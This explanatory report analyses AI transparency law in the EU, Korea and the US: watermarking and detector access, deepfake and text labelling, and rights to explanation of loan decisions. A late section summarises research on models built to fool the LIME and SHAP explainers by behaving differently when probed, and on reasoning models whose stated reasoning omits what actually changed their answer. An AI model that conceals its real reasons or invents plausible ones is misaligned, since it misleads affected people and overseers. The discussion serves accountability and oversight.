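Marking exempt text is probably lawful. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that an exemption from the duty to mark is not a ban on marking. But marking exempt text makes a positive result less informative, because the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A university that treated the result as proof of cheating could punish a student for using Claude to translate their own work.

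### Fragile marks and closed detectors

The obvious objection to marking is that people who want to deceive will remove the marks. InfoQ reports that open-source developers began releasing removal tools within hours of the rollout. A mark can also survive edits that change the meaning of the text. If someone adds "not" to a watermarked health leaflet, the detector will still attribute the dangerous new version to the AI provider. Puccetti sees a trade-off between marks that survive editing, which are open to this kind of abuse, and signatures that nobody can forge, which are easy to remove.

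One defence of marking is that most people who share AI content aren't trying to hide where it came from. They forward a picture or paste an answer, and the mark often survives. This defence is fair for images, which can carry two independent marks, but weaker for text, because ordinary rewording can remove the only mark there is. A missing mark doesn't show that a person made the image or text.

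A mark is also of little use if people can't check for it. Puccetti noted in a study completed in January 2026 that none of the major providers of text generators offered a user-friendly way to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI now have text detectors, but only approved organisations can use them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, said he was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

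OpenAI justifies the restriction by citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a teacher who checks 300 essays written without AI should expect about three false alarms. Anthropic says its limited access is consistent with its commitments under the code. But under the Commission's guidelines, means of detection must be available to the people who may be exposed to the content, and a closed preview for selected organisations doesn't achieve that. Providers can answer that a dependable public detector isn't yet feasible, but no court has decided whether that argument is sufficient.

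Opening the detectors would create a further problem. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all offer the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Someone who wanted to check a post would have to ask all hundred. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of texts, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm on a human-written post would be:

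1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Automatically sending each query to all the detectors would save time but not change this figure. To change it, detectors would need much stricter thresholds, which would make them miss more AI text. A signpost in the content that identifies the one detector to use avoids the problem, but only if it survives copying and editing.

In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects to the whole approach, calling it "Machine-Only Transparency". A provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) while people who receive a marked picture don't know that AI made it. The Act partly addresses this by separately requiring visible labels on deepfakes and some texts. Messaging apps and social networks could cover the remaining cases by reading the marks and showing a notice to everyone who sees the image, but Article 50 doesn't require them to.

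## Labelling deepfakes and AI-written text for people

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires a label that people can see or hear on deepfakes, and on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI tool professionally, must add the label. The provider's machine-readable mark isn't enough, because people can't perceive it and most won't check for a watermark when they scroll past a fake video.

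Korea's AI Basic Act makes the business that offers the AI tool responsible for labelling. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require labels on content.

### What counts as a deepfake

Under the EU AI Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-manipulated image, recording or video that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". It must also be something that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission explains the parts of this definition in its guidelines:

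- Resemblance: the content is very similar to its subject, though not necessarily identical.
- Existing: the subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
- Persons, objects, places, entities or events: these include consumer goods, buildings and animals as well as people.
- False appearance: the content could mislead someone about how it was made or whether what it shows is true. The deployer doesn't have to intend this.

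The Commission reads "existing" broadly. It would count a realistic video of an invented doctor as a deepfake, even though the video resembles no particular doctor, because it can deceive people just as well. A deployer could argue in court for a literal reading, but labelling the video would cost much less than a lawsuit.

The test for false appearance is also stricter than the one for chatbots, which is based on an average member of the audience. For deepfakes, it may be enough that the content would fool children, elderly people or others who know little about AI, if the deployer can foresee that they will see it.

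| Content made or altered with AI | Deepfake? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | A harmless purpose makes no difference |
| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters | Yes | Listeners would think the presenters were speaking |
| A cloned voice for a character in an audiobook | No | Nobody is deceived about who the narrator is |
| A product that looks better than the real one | Yes | Buyers may be misled about what they will get |
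| A real car in front of an AI-made landscape | No | The advertisement still shows the car accurately |
| A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower | No | Nobody would take it for a real event |

Small edits don't usually create a deepfake. The Commission gives colour correction, noise reduction and removing a passer-by from the background as examples. A restaurant could use AI to correct the colours in a photo of its burger without a label, but it would need one if the AI made the burger thicker. The standard is stricter for news photographs, because substantial changes to the background can alter what readers believe happened.

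### Art, satire and fiction

The EU AI Act has a lighter rule for deepfakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose them, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission's examples are a film with a digitally de-aged actor and an altered picture that mocks a politician's decisions.

The audience has to be able to recognise what kind of work it is. A fake teleshopping video with simulated customers doesn't qualify, and neither does a picture of celebrities doing something they never did if it has no satirical or fictional purpose. The ordinary rule applies to a work that is both informative and creative, so a documentary that uses a cloned voice to recreate a politician's phone call would usually need an ordinary label.

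Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, complains that there is no detailed guidance on what this lighter disclosure should look like. That is a little harsh, since the code, published by the European Commission, suggests putting the label in the credits, on a cinema ticket, in an exhibition leaflet or on the packaging. But the code gives end credits as an example while also requiring disclosure by the time people first see the deepfake, so a film studio would be safer putting the notice at the start.

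A label doesn't replace the consent of the person depicted where the law requires it.

### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty for text covers only published text that is intended to inform its readers about something of public interest, such as politics, health, consumer safety or the economy. The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, even if they have to pay.

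The labelling duty covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning, an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council, and the AI-written parts of a listed company's report to investors. It doesn't cover fantasy novels or ordinary product descriptions, although it may cover a product description that makes health claims. A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user needs no label because it isn't published.

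These texts don't need a label if either a human has reviewed them or an editor has exercised control over them, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing them. According to the Commission, reviewers need relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts. An editor must be able to change or reject the text on its substance. Correcting the spelling or having a second AI system review the text isn't enough.

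The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. Suppose an editor approves a long article and an AI tool then cuts it to three paragraphs for the newspaper's app. The newspaper then has to label the short version unless someone reviews it too.

### What evidence a publisher should keep

Media companies that sign the code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. The code, as published by the European Commission, requires other signatories to have a written policy that identifies who holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures for review. They must also publish contact details for whoever is responsible, but they don't have to document each review.

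However, the Commission's guidelines warn that the mere existence of an editorial policy doesn't satisfy the exception. A publisher that can produce only a policy would struggle to show that anyone had checked a particular article. It would be wise to keep a short record for each AI-written text, with:

- the AI draft and the published version
- the reviewer's name and the date
- the facts checked and the sources used
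- the name of whoever approved publication, and any later changes made with AI

The records also have to be believable. If a website publishes 400 AI-written articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, the time available for each article is:

(2 × 480 minutes) ÷ 400 = 2.4 minutes

Nobody can properly check the facts of a news article in that time, so the website should label its articles whatever its records show.

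### What the label looks like

The code's labelling section had 219 signatories on 18 November 2026, including the advertising group Dentsu and several McCann agencies, according to the European Commission. Their labels must have the capital letters "AI" as the main visual element. If a national language law rules out English, they can use the local abbreviation. The EU offers free icons that read "AI generated", "AI modified" or "AI", but companies may design their own.

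People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything. The European Commission sets out where it goes in each type of content:

| Content | Where the label goes |
|---|---|
| Image | Where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner |
| Video | At the beginning, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after every interruption |
| Audio | A short spoken notice at the beginning, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate, and a visible label if there is a screen |
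| Text | At the top or near the headline |

The label should be part of the content, or at least appear to be on it, and signatories must try to keep it there as the content spreads. The code therefore asks for repeated labels in videos, since someone may see only a clip from the middle. Labels must also work for people with disabilities. For example, a phone could vibrate before playing a deepfake recording to a deaf user who relies on captions.

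### Korea's rule for realistic output

Article 31(3) of Korea's AI Basic Act covers AI-made sound, images and video that are difficult to distinguish from reality. The AI business operator must tell users, in a way they can clearly recognise, that an AI system made the output. The operator can't use a machine-readable label instead, as it can for ordinary output.

According to Shin & Kim, the ministry's guidelines require a realistic video to carry a label, such as a logo, for its entire length. This is stricter than the EU code's minimum. For audio, a short notice at the beginning is enough. If users can download or share the output, the label has to be in the output, not just on the app's screen.

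Korea also has a lighter rule for artistic and creative works. To avoid disturbing the audience, the operator can show the notice before or after the work, or give it in a form that isn't visible. This rule is awkward to apply because the operator of a video generator often can't know whether a customer is making a short film or a fake news report.

The operator must take account of its main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. An app for children therefore needs simple wording, and one for blind people needs a spoken notice. But the tool's users are not necessarily the people who later watch the video. The EU's rule is based on the content's audience, which makes more sense for a deepfake because its maker already knows it is fake.

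The AI Basic Act provides no penalty for a Korean customer who crops out the logo and posts the video, because the customer is only a user.

### Platforms and people who post

Neither the EU AI Act nor Korea's AI Basic Act requires social networks to label deepfakes that other people upload. The EU's Digital Services Act does require very large platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and the European Commission notes that the law's suggested measures include prominently marking realistic fakes. That measure covers fakes made with any technology, including ordinary photo editing. Deployers can use a platform's labelling tool to comply with Article 50(4) of the AI Act if the label is clear enough, but they remain responsible for the label.

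Korea's government tried to close the larger gap in its labelling rules before the AI Basic Act took effect. In December 2025 it announced that anyone who makes or edits AI photos or videos and posts them would have to label them. Users would not be allowed to remove the labels, and platforms would have to make sure that advertisers complied. PBS's *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI generated ads* reports that the government wanted the rules in force by early 2026.

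In January, the lawmaker Cho In-cheol proposed similar duties for posters and platforms in a bill to amend the Network Act, Korea's main law on online services (Digital Today). His bill would go further than the EU AI Act, which exempts people who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons. Another bill to preserve AI labels followed in June and was still under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Network Act including provisions on preservation of AI-generated labels* (2026).

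In July, Korean lawmaker Kim Woo-young introduced a bill to relax part of the AI Basic Act's labelling duty for generative AI (박, 2026, *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의*).

According to the law firm BKL, an amendment to the Network Act that took effect on 7 July 2026 requires large platforms to respond to reports of false or manipulated information. It doesn't require them to label AI content. On 16 November, Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at BKL, told a seminar in Seoul that the platforms where AI content spreads still had no responsibility for labelling it (ZDNet Korea).

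### A celebrity video in Paris and Seoul

Suppose the New York advertising agency uses a video generator it bought to make a 30-second perfume advertisement. In the advertisement, a realistic replica of a famous actor, made with the actor's consent, walks through a hotel and praises the perfume. The agency shows the advertisement on public screens in Paris and Seoul.

| Question | Paris | Seoul |
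|---|---|---|
| Is it a deepfake? | Yes, the replica looks like the real actor | Yes, it is difficult to distinguish from reality |
| Who must label it? | The agency, as deployer | The company offering the generator, if Korea's Act reaches it |
| How long must the label show? | At the beginning and, where possible, at intervals | For the whole video |
| What if the agency removes the generator's logo? | It still has to provide a label of its own | No penalty under the AI Basic Act |

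In Paris, the agency might claim that the advertisement is a creative work and use the lighter rule. The European Commission accepts this for some advertisements, but not for purely commercial ones. An actor praising a perfume is close to an ordinary endorsement, so the agency should use the full label. People will walk past the screen at different moments, so the label should stay visible throughout the advertisement. French law requires advertising to be in French, so the label may have to read "IA" (*intelligence artificielle*).

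The perfume company may be a deployer too if it ordered the replica and decided how to use it.

When the video runs in Seoul, it is unclear whether anyone has a duty under the AI Basic Act. The agency is only a user. The generator's provider sold its service to a customer in New York and may not know that the video is running in Korea, though the Act covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market.

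Korean advertising rules may fill this gap. Since 1 June 2026, advertisers have had to disclose AI-generated "virtual persons" in endorsements. According to Chambers' *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI related advertising*, a video must display words such as "Virtual Person" close to the character for as long as the character appears. The rules list celebrities and virtual persons separately, so a replica of a real actor could fall into either group, but the perfume company should add the words anyway. The replica also shouldn't claim to have worn the perfume for years, because an invented experience can make the advertisement unlawful even with a label.

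The simplest solution is one video with a permanent AI label and a version of the text for each city. The actor's fans may still miss the label on a busy street.

### Whether labels help people judge content

In a survey of 900 users of YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, 85.6 percent wanted platforms to disclose AI content (Lee, 2026, *8 in 10 Korean social media users want AI content labels*). That preference doesn't show whether labels improve people's judgement.

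People seem to understand some labels better than others. The EU tested designs for its icon in several member states and found that icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice, according to the European Commission. The code doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the difference.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-made images. Every label tested made people less likely to believe the claims that came with the images. Labels that only identified the image as AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to share or otherwise engage with it. Warnings that the content could mislead had more effect.

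Labels can also reduce belief in true information. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) report two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label, and it arose because participants assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

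The EU's exception for reviewed text makes that assumption more reasonable, though it is often wrong. If publishers label only what the law requires, a labelled news article is one that nobody has properly reviewed, and readers are right to be more careful with it. A newspaper that, out of honesty, also labels carefully edited articles may lose trust it deserves.

Labelling some fakes may also lead people to trust unlabelled ones more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 5,271 people. When some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, participants rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than when there were no warnings. AI labels are not fact-checks, so the effect may be weaker for them. But many deepfakes will lack a label, because the people who post them are exempt, break the law or, in Korea, have no duty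 to label them.

The case for labelling is therefore strongest for realistic fakes of people and events, where a label lets viewers know that they aren't seeing a real recording. It is weaker for text, because an article can be accurate or false whether AI or a person wrote it. Public information about both kinds of label should explain that a missing label doesn't mean the content is real.

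## Explaining decisions about individuals

People whose bank turns down their loan application need to know why, not just that AI was involved. Knowing the reasons lets them correct a mistake in their data, notice discrimination or work out what to change before they apply again.

In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main privacy law, both give people a right to an explanation. Korea's AI Basic Act and its privacy law each cover some of what the EU rules cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no rules on this, but other American laws do. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations let people ask how a business used automated technology to make a significant decision about them. Federal credit law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons.

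### When Article 86 covers a decision

The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, gives an affected person a right to an explanation under these conditions:

- The system is a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than a safety component of critical infrastructure.
- The deployer took a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.
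- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The person asks the deployer for an explanation.

Patients therefore can't use Article 86 to ask about a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 probably also excludes systems that escape the high-risk category through an exception in Article 6(3), such as the one for narrow procedural tasks. Most scholars take this view, including Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry. But Wendehorst and Dorffner think a deployer can't avoid explaining itself just by claiming that it used a high-risk system only for a minor task, since any bank could then defeat the right.

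The right to an explanation can still apply when a human makes the final decision. It is less clear how much the AI system must have contributed. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, while recital 171 refers to decisions based mainly on that output. Wendehorst and Dorffner include any use that could substantially influence the result. On their reading, a loan officer who weighs a credit score against an interview must still explain the score's part in the decision. A bank could cite the recital to argue that it owes no explanation because the interview mattered more.

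Most scholars think the right to an explanation covers only unfavourable decisions, so an applicant who gets the loan can't demand reasons. A loan at a higher interest rate is a borderline case. *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the same ministry commissioned from the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, recommends a broad reading in doubtful cases.

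The condition about harm as the person sees it is oddly worded. Wendehorst and Dorffner apply it only to decisions that have no legal effects but affect someone in a similarly significant way. If an authority withdraws a benefit, the recipient's legal position changes, so they needn't claim harm. A loan refusal doesn't change the applicant's legal position, so the applicant should say in the request how it affects their rights, for example by explaining that they suspect discrimination. The Research Institute warns that lawyers disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough.

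Article 86 sets no deadline or form for the explanation. The manual suggests borrowing the GDPR's rules, under which an organisation normally has to answer within a month and free of charge. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. The manual also interprets this as a duty to tell people about the right to an explanation. Article 26(11) doesn't mention that right, but few people would use it if they didn't know it existed.

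Some applicants will suspect, but not know, that a bank used AI. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that a company should have to explain how it reached its decision if objective evidence, such as the widespread use of AI in its industry, supports that suspicion.

### What the deployer must explain

Under Article 86, the person must receive "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

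The explanation of the system's role should cover what it did, such as sorting applications, calculating a score or recommending a refusal, and how much it contributed to the decision. The Research Institute considers it enough to rate that contribution as low, medium or high. The deployer should also say what the human did, including whether they could correct the result and whether they did.

The manual lists the main elements of the decision as the data about the person, the criteria that counted most, their weight, a rough account of how the system processes data, and the most important consequences for the person. The deployer doesn't have to disclose the code. The Act contains no such list, so courts may require less. But an explanation would hardly be meaningful without the person's data or the criteria that counted against them.

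Exceptions in EU or national law can limit the right. According to the manual, a deployer may leave out some details to protect trade secrets but can't withhold the whole explanation. Lack of knowledge doesn't exempt a deployer, so a bank should make sure its vendor's documents allow it to explain individual scores.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

Going by the Act's wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113, which Holistic AI reproduces in its amended form, sets that date for the whole Act and then lists exceptions. The Digital Omnibus postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which Article 113 does not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date still stands for provisions without their own date. The reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu's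 *Article 86* also gives August 2026, though it may show the original date.

The European Union attributed the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time. That supports this reading, because a bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

The main argument against the August date is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until December 2027, there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. Defenders of the August date could reply that Article 86 requires only the Annex III list, which already exists, but that is hard to reconcile with the majority view on Article 6(3), which treats Article 86 as dependent on the whole of Article 6.

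The history of Article 86 also suggests that its place in Chapter IX is a poor guide to the date it applies. The European Parliament added the article late in the negotiations, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's version contained a similar provision. Wendehorst and Dorffner agree with critics who would have put it near Article 26, with the other duties of deployers. If the legislators had put it there, the Omnibus would have postponed it.

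Article 111(2), a transitional rule, also creates a difficulty. It exempts operators of older high-risk systems from the Act until the systems' design changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers, and every credit-scoring tool in use today reached the market before December 2027. If the rule covers Article 86, nobody can use the right to an explanation yet, whatever its official start date. A literal reading would also exempt older high-risk systems from Article 50, which goes too far. But the recitals of the Omnibus connect the transitional rule with provisions "applicable to high-risk AI systems", and Article 86 is one of those.

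The Commission hasn't clearly answered the question. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the obligations for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the Omnibus postponed "the rules on high-risk AI systems". Both statements fit the later date, but neither mentions Article 86. The two Austrian publications assumed August 2026, but they predate the Omnibus, and Wendehorst and Dorffner expressly allowed for changes.

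The later date seems more likely, because Article 86 depends on a category that hasn't yet taken effect. Until a court decides, however, a bank that rejects a request on this ground takes a risk for little benefit, because the GDPR will often require much the same explanation.

The transitional rule will matter for longer than the dispute about the date. If a bank buys its tool in 2026 and the design never changes significantly, an applicant the bank rejects in 2029 may still have no right under Article 86.

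### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The GDPR has applied since 2018, and its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A controller may take such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a contract or consent is the basis, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

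Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision about them, and about the decision's significance and expected consequences.

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers those based "solely" on automated processing, so it seemed that a company could easily avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its December 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Wendehorst and Dorffner think this removed much of the need for a separate right to an explanation in the AI Act.

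For years lawyers disagreed about whether "the logic involved" meant a general description of the software or the reasons for a particular result. The Court settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The company that ran the check refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets.

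The Court decided that she had a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach her result, according to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested that the controller could say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

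A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by invoking trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC concludes that the GDPR takes precedence whenever its right to an explanation applies. The Research Institute finds the relationship unclear and advises companies to answer under both laws. This advice is sensible because a company can do so in one letter, and applicants shouldn't have to know which law their request falls under.

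Article 86 adds most when a human really makes the decision. If a loan officer has the training and authority to depart from a score, and regularly does so, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 would still require the bank to explain the score's role.

Borrowers in the EU should soon depend less on either right. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to let consumers obtain a clear explanation and request a review when a credit check involves automated processing. The national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the directive also requires credit checks to rest on relevant information such as income and expenses, not on health data or social networks. An explanation that lists the data used can therefore show that a lender broke this rule.

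### Korea's two laws

Under Article 3 of Korea's AI Basic Act, affected persons should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result. The explanation need only go as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Article 3 covers AI in general, not just high-impact AI, but it is one of the Act's basic principles and doesn't specify whom to ask, how soon they must answer or what happens if they don't.

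Article 34 is more specific. Operators of high-impact AI must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining:

- the final result
- the main criteria that the AI used to reach it
- an overview of the training data

This duty also applies only as far as technically feasible. Operators must publicly post the main points of the plan, so a rejected applicant can read them, but those points needn't cover the applicant's own case.

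Korea's exception for technical feasibility could remove much of the duty, because an operator that chose an opaque model might claim that nobody can explain its results. A Korean court could respond that the operator can at least disclose the data it entered, the score and the approval threshold, since none of these requires looking inside the model. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent exception.

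Korea's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Act, provides a right that is easier to use. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision. They can also refuse the decision in some cases if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The Credit Information Act is more specific about loans. Applicants can ask for the result of an automated credit assessment, its main criteria and an overview of the information used. They can also submit favourable information and ask for a new calculation.

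These privacy and credit rights cover only automated decisions, so a Korean bank can avoid them by giving an employee a real part in the decision. The applicant can then rely only on the AI Basic Act, which may not help if the bank counts as a mere user of its vendor's AI.

### Which rights a person can enforce

| Right | Decisions covered | Does it apply now? | What a person can do after a refusal to explain |
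|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on an Annex III system's output, even if a human decides | Arguable | Complain to the market surveillance authority; sue where national law allows |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Automated, or heavily dependent on an automated score | Yes | Complain to the data protection authority, sue, claim compensation |
| Korea's AI Basic Act, Articles 3 and 34 | Article 3: AI in general; Article 34: high-impact AI | Yes | Report a breach of Article 34 to the ministry; no procedure for an individual claim |
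| Korea's privacy law, Article 37-2 | Fully automated | Yes | Complain to the privacy commission or sue |

The GDPR is the strongest of these. Courts have already interpreted it, and a company that ignores a request can be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act sets no maximum fine for breaches of Article 86. The Research Institute concludes that breaches carry no direct sanction. Wendehorst and Dorffner reply that member states must still introduce effective penalties, because the Act requires them for every infringement. Their argument is better, but it does little to help people in countries that haven't introduced such penalties.

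Claiming damages would also be difficult. Wendehorst and Dorffner say a missing explanation harms people mainly by reducing their chance of challenging the decision, which is hard to value in money. Austria's consumer conciliation schemes are a cheaper route, but only for people who have a contract with the company. They would be open to a customer who got a loan on bad terms but not to an applicant whom the bank rejected.

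BEUC wants the Commission to issue guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Under its proposal, a company that thinks it owes no explanation would have to say why within a short, fixed time. Article 86 gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation, which doesn't clearly support providing one automatically. But the proposal addresses a real problem, because studies cited by the Research Institute found that companies often ignore requests for information or answer them inadequately. The Omnibus required the Commission to write guidelines on deployers' duties under Article 26 but didn't mention Article 86.

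### A refused loan

Suppose Ms Ruiz asks the Madrid bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank's tool has learned from past loans how many points to add or subtract for each fact about an applicant. Everyone starts with 500 points and needs 560.

| Fact about Ms Ruiz | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of €2,100 a month | +60 |
| No missed payments in three years | +50 |
| Existing repayments of €620 a month | −45 |
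| Five months in her current job | −35 |

500 + 60 + 50 − 45 − 35 = 530

A loan officer looks at the file and refuses the loan. Officers at this bank hardly ever depart from the score, so the GDPR probably applies. The bank could write:

> We refused your loan because our software gave you 530 points and we require 560. Your income and your record of paying on time raised your score. Your existing repayments of €620 a month lowered it by 45 points, and being in your current job for only five months lowered it by 35. You would have had 565 points if your repayments had been below €400 a month, or if you had been in your job for a year. We don't share this score with other lenders. You can ask us to reconsider, send us your comments and contest the decision.

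The sentence about 565 points shows what would have changed the result, as the Court suggested. It also helps Ms Ruiz challenge the decision. If her employer merely renewed her contract five months ago and she has worked there for six years, she can prove it and ask for a new decision.

For Article 86, the bank should add a paragraph on the system's role and the officer's part:

> The score was the main reason for our decision. A loan officer checked your payslips and could have approved the loan despite the score, but saw no reason to. If you think we have broken the AI Act, you can complain to the market surveillance authority.

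The Act doesn't expressly require the last sentence, but the Research Institute recommends it.

Now suppose an applicant in Seoul has the same score, and the branch there decides without human involvement. If the bank is an operator of high-impact AI, its explanation under the AI Basic Act could read:

> Our AI system refused your application because your score of 530 was below our limit of 560. The main criteria were income, existing repayments, time in your current job and payment record. The developer trained the system on the repayment records of about 200,000 past loans.

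The overview of training data has no counterpart in the Madrid letter. It wouldn't help this applicant much, although it might if the records covered only salaried employees and the applicant were self-employed. To meet the privacy law too, the bank should add how the applicant's data affected the result:

> Your existing repayments and short time in your job lowered your score. Your income and payment record raised it.

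### A deficient explanation

Ms Ruiz might instead receive this:

> We assessed your application with advanced AI, which considers many factors, including your financial situation. Unfortunately, you did not meet our criteria. To protect our trade secrets, we cannot provide further details. Our staff oversee all AI decisions.

Even if every sentence in the letter were true, she still wouldn't know what counted against her. She couldn't discover the mistake about her job because the letter doesn't mention her job. The remark about trade secrets leaves out the GDPR's requirement to submit the disputed details to an authority or a court. She also can't tell from "Our staff oversee all AI decisions" whether anyone read her file.

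A letter can also fail by including too much detail. If the bank sent Ms Ruiz 40 pages of formulas, she would have the whole calculation but no explanation she could use.

A more subtle fault is to list every factor without saying which ones counted against the applicant. "We considered your income, repayments, employment and payment history" would fit every applicant, including those who got a loan. Anyone checking a bank's letters could compare ten of them. If all ten give the same reasons in the same order, they probably don't explain individual decisions.

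### Whether explanations reflect what the system did

A letter can be specific and clear and still give the wrong reasons. Ms Ruiz's tool adds points, so the bank can read the reasons directly from the calculation. Many AI models combine hundreds of facts in ways that make the effect of each one hard to isolate. For these models, companies use other software to estimate how much each fact contributed, often by changing the inputs slightly and seeing how the score changes.

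Different methods of this kind can give different reasons for the same decision, so a bank could choose whichever method gave the least embarrassing ones. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first released in 2022, and 21 said they had run into disagreements between methods in their work.

A dishonest developer could go further and build a model that hides its discrimination from explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues tested two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, on models they had designed to discriminate. One model used data on German loan applicants and decided by gender, except when it received the artificial inputs that the explanation methods generate. The explanations could then point to a harmless factor instead of gender. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. The experiment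 does not show that lenders do this.

Language models raise a different problem, because they can write a convincing reason for almost anything. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent, so in most cases a reader of the reasoning wouldn't have learned what had changed the answer.

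Those models are now old and were tested on exam questions, so the percentages don't carry over to a bank's loan decisions. But the result is a good reason not to paste a chatbot's own explanation for rejecting someone into a letter. The same applies when a scoring tool makes the decision and a chatbot only writes the letter, because the chatbot may invent plausible reasons that the tool never used.

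Testing each reason before sending the letter is safer. The bank can change only Ms Ruiz's repayments, from €620 to €390, and run the tool again. If the score rises to 565, the letter's statement is true. This works even for an opaque model, as long as the bank uses the version that made the original decision. The test won't prove that the letter mentions every important factor, so the bank should also change facts that the letter leaves out, such as her postcode. If a different postcode would have got her the loan, the letter is missing something she needs to know.

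## Writing and publishing a safety framework

Of the four invented firms, only the San Francisco lab has to write a safety framework. California already requires the lab to publish it, and New York soon will. Under the EU's code of practice, the lab gives a similar document to the AI Office and publishes a summary only in some cases. Korea requires developers of very large models to manage risks and submit the results to the ministry, but they do not have to publish those results.

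### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The two state laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition limits what a framework has to cover. The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

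- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
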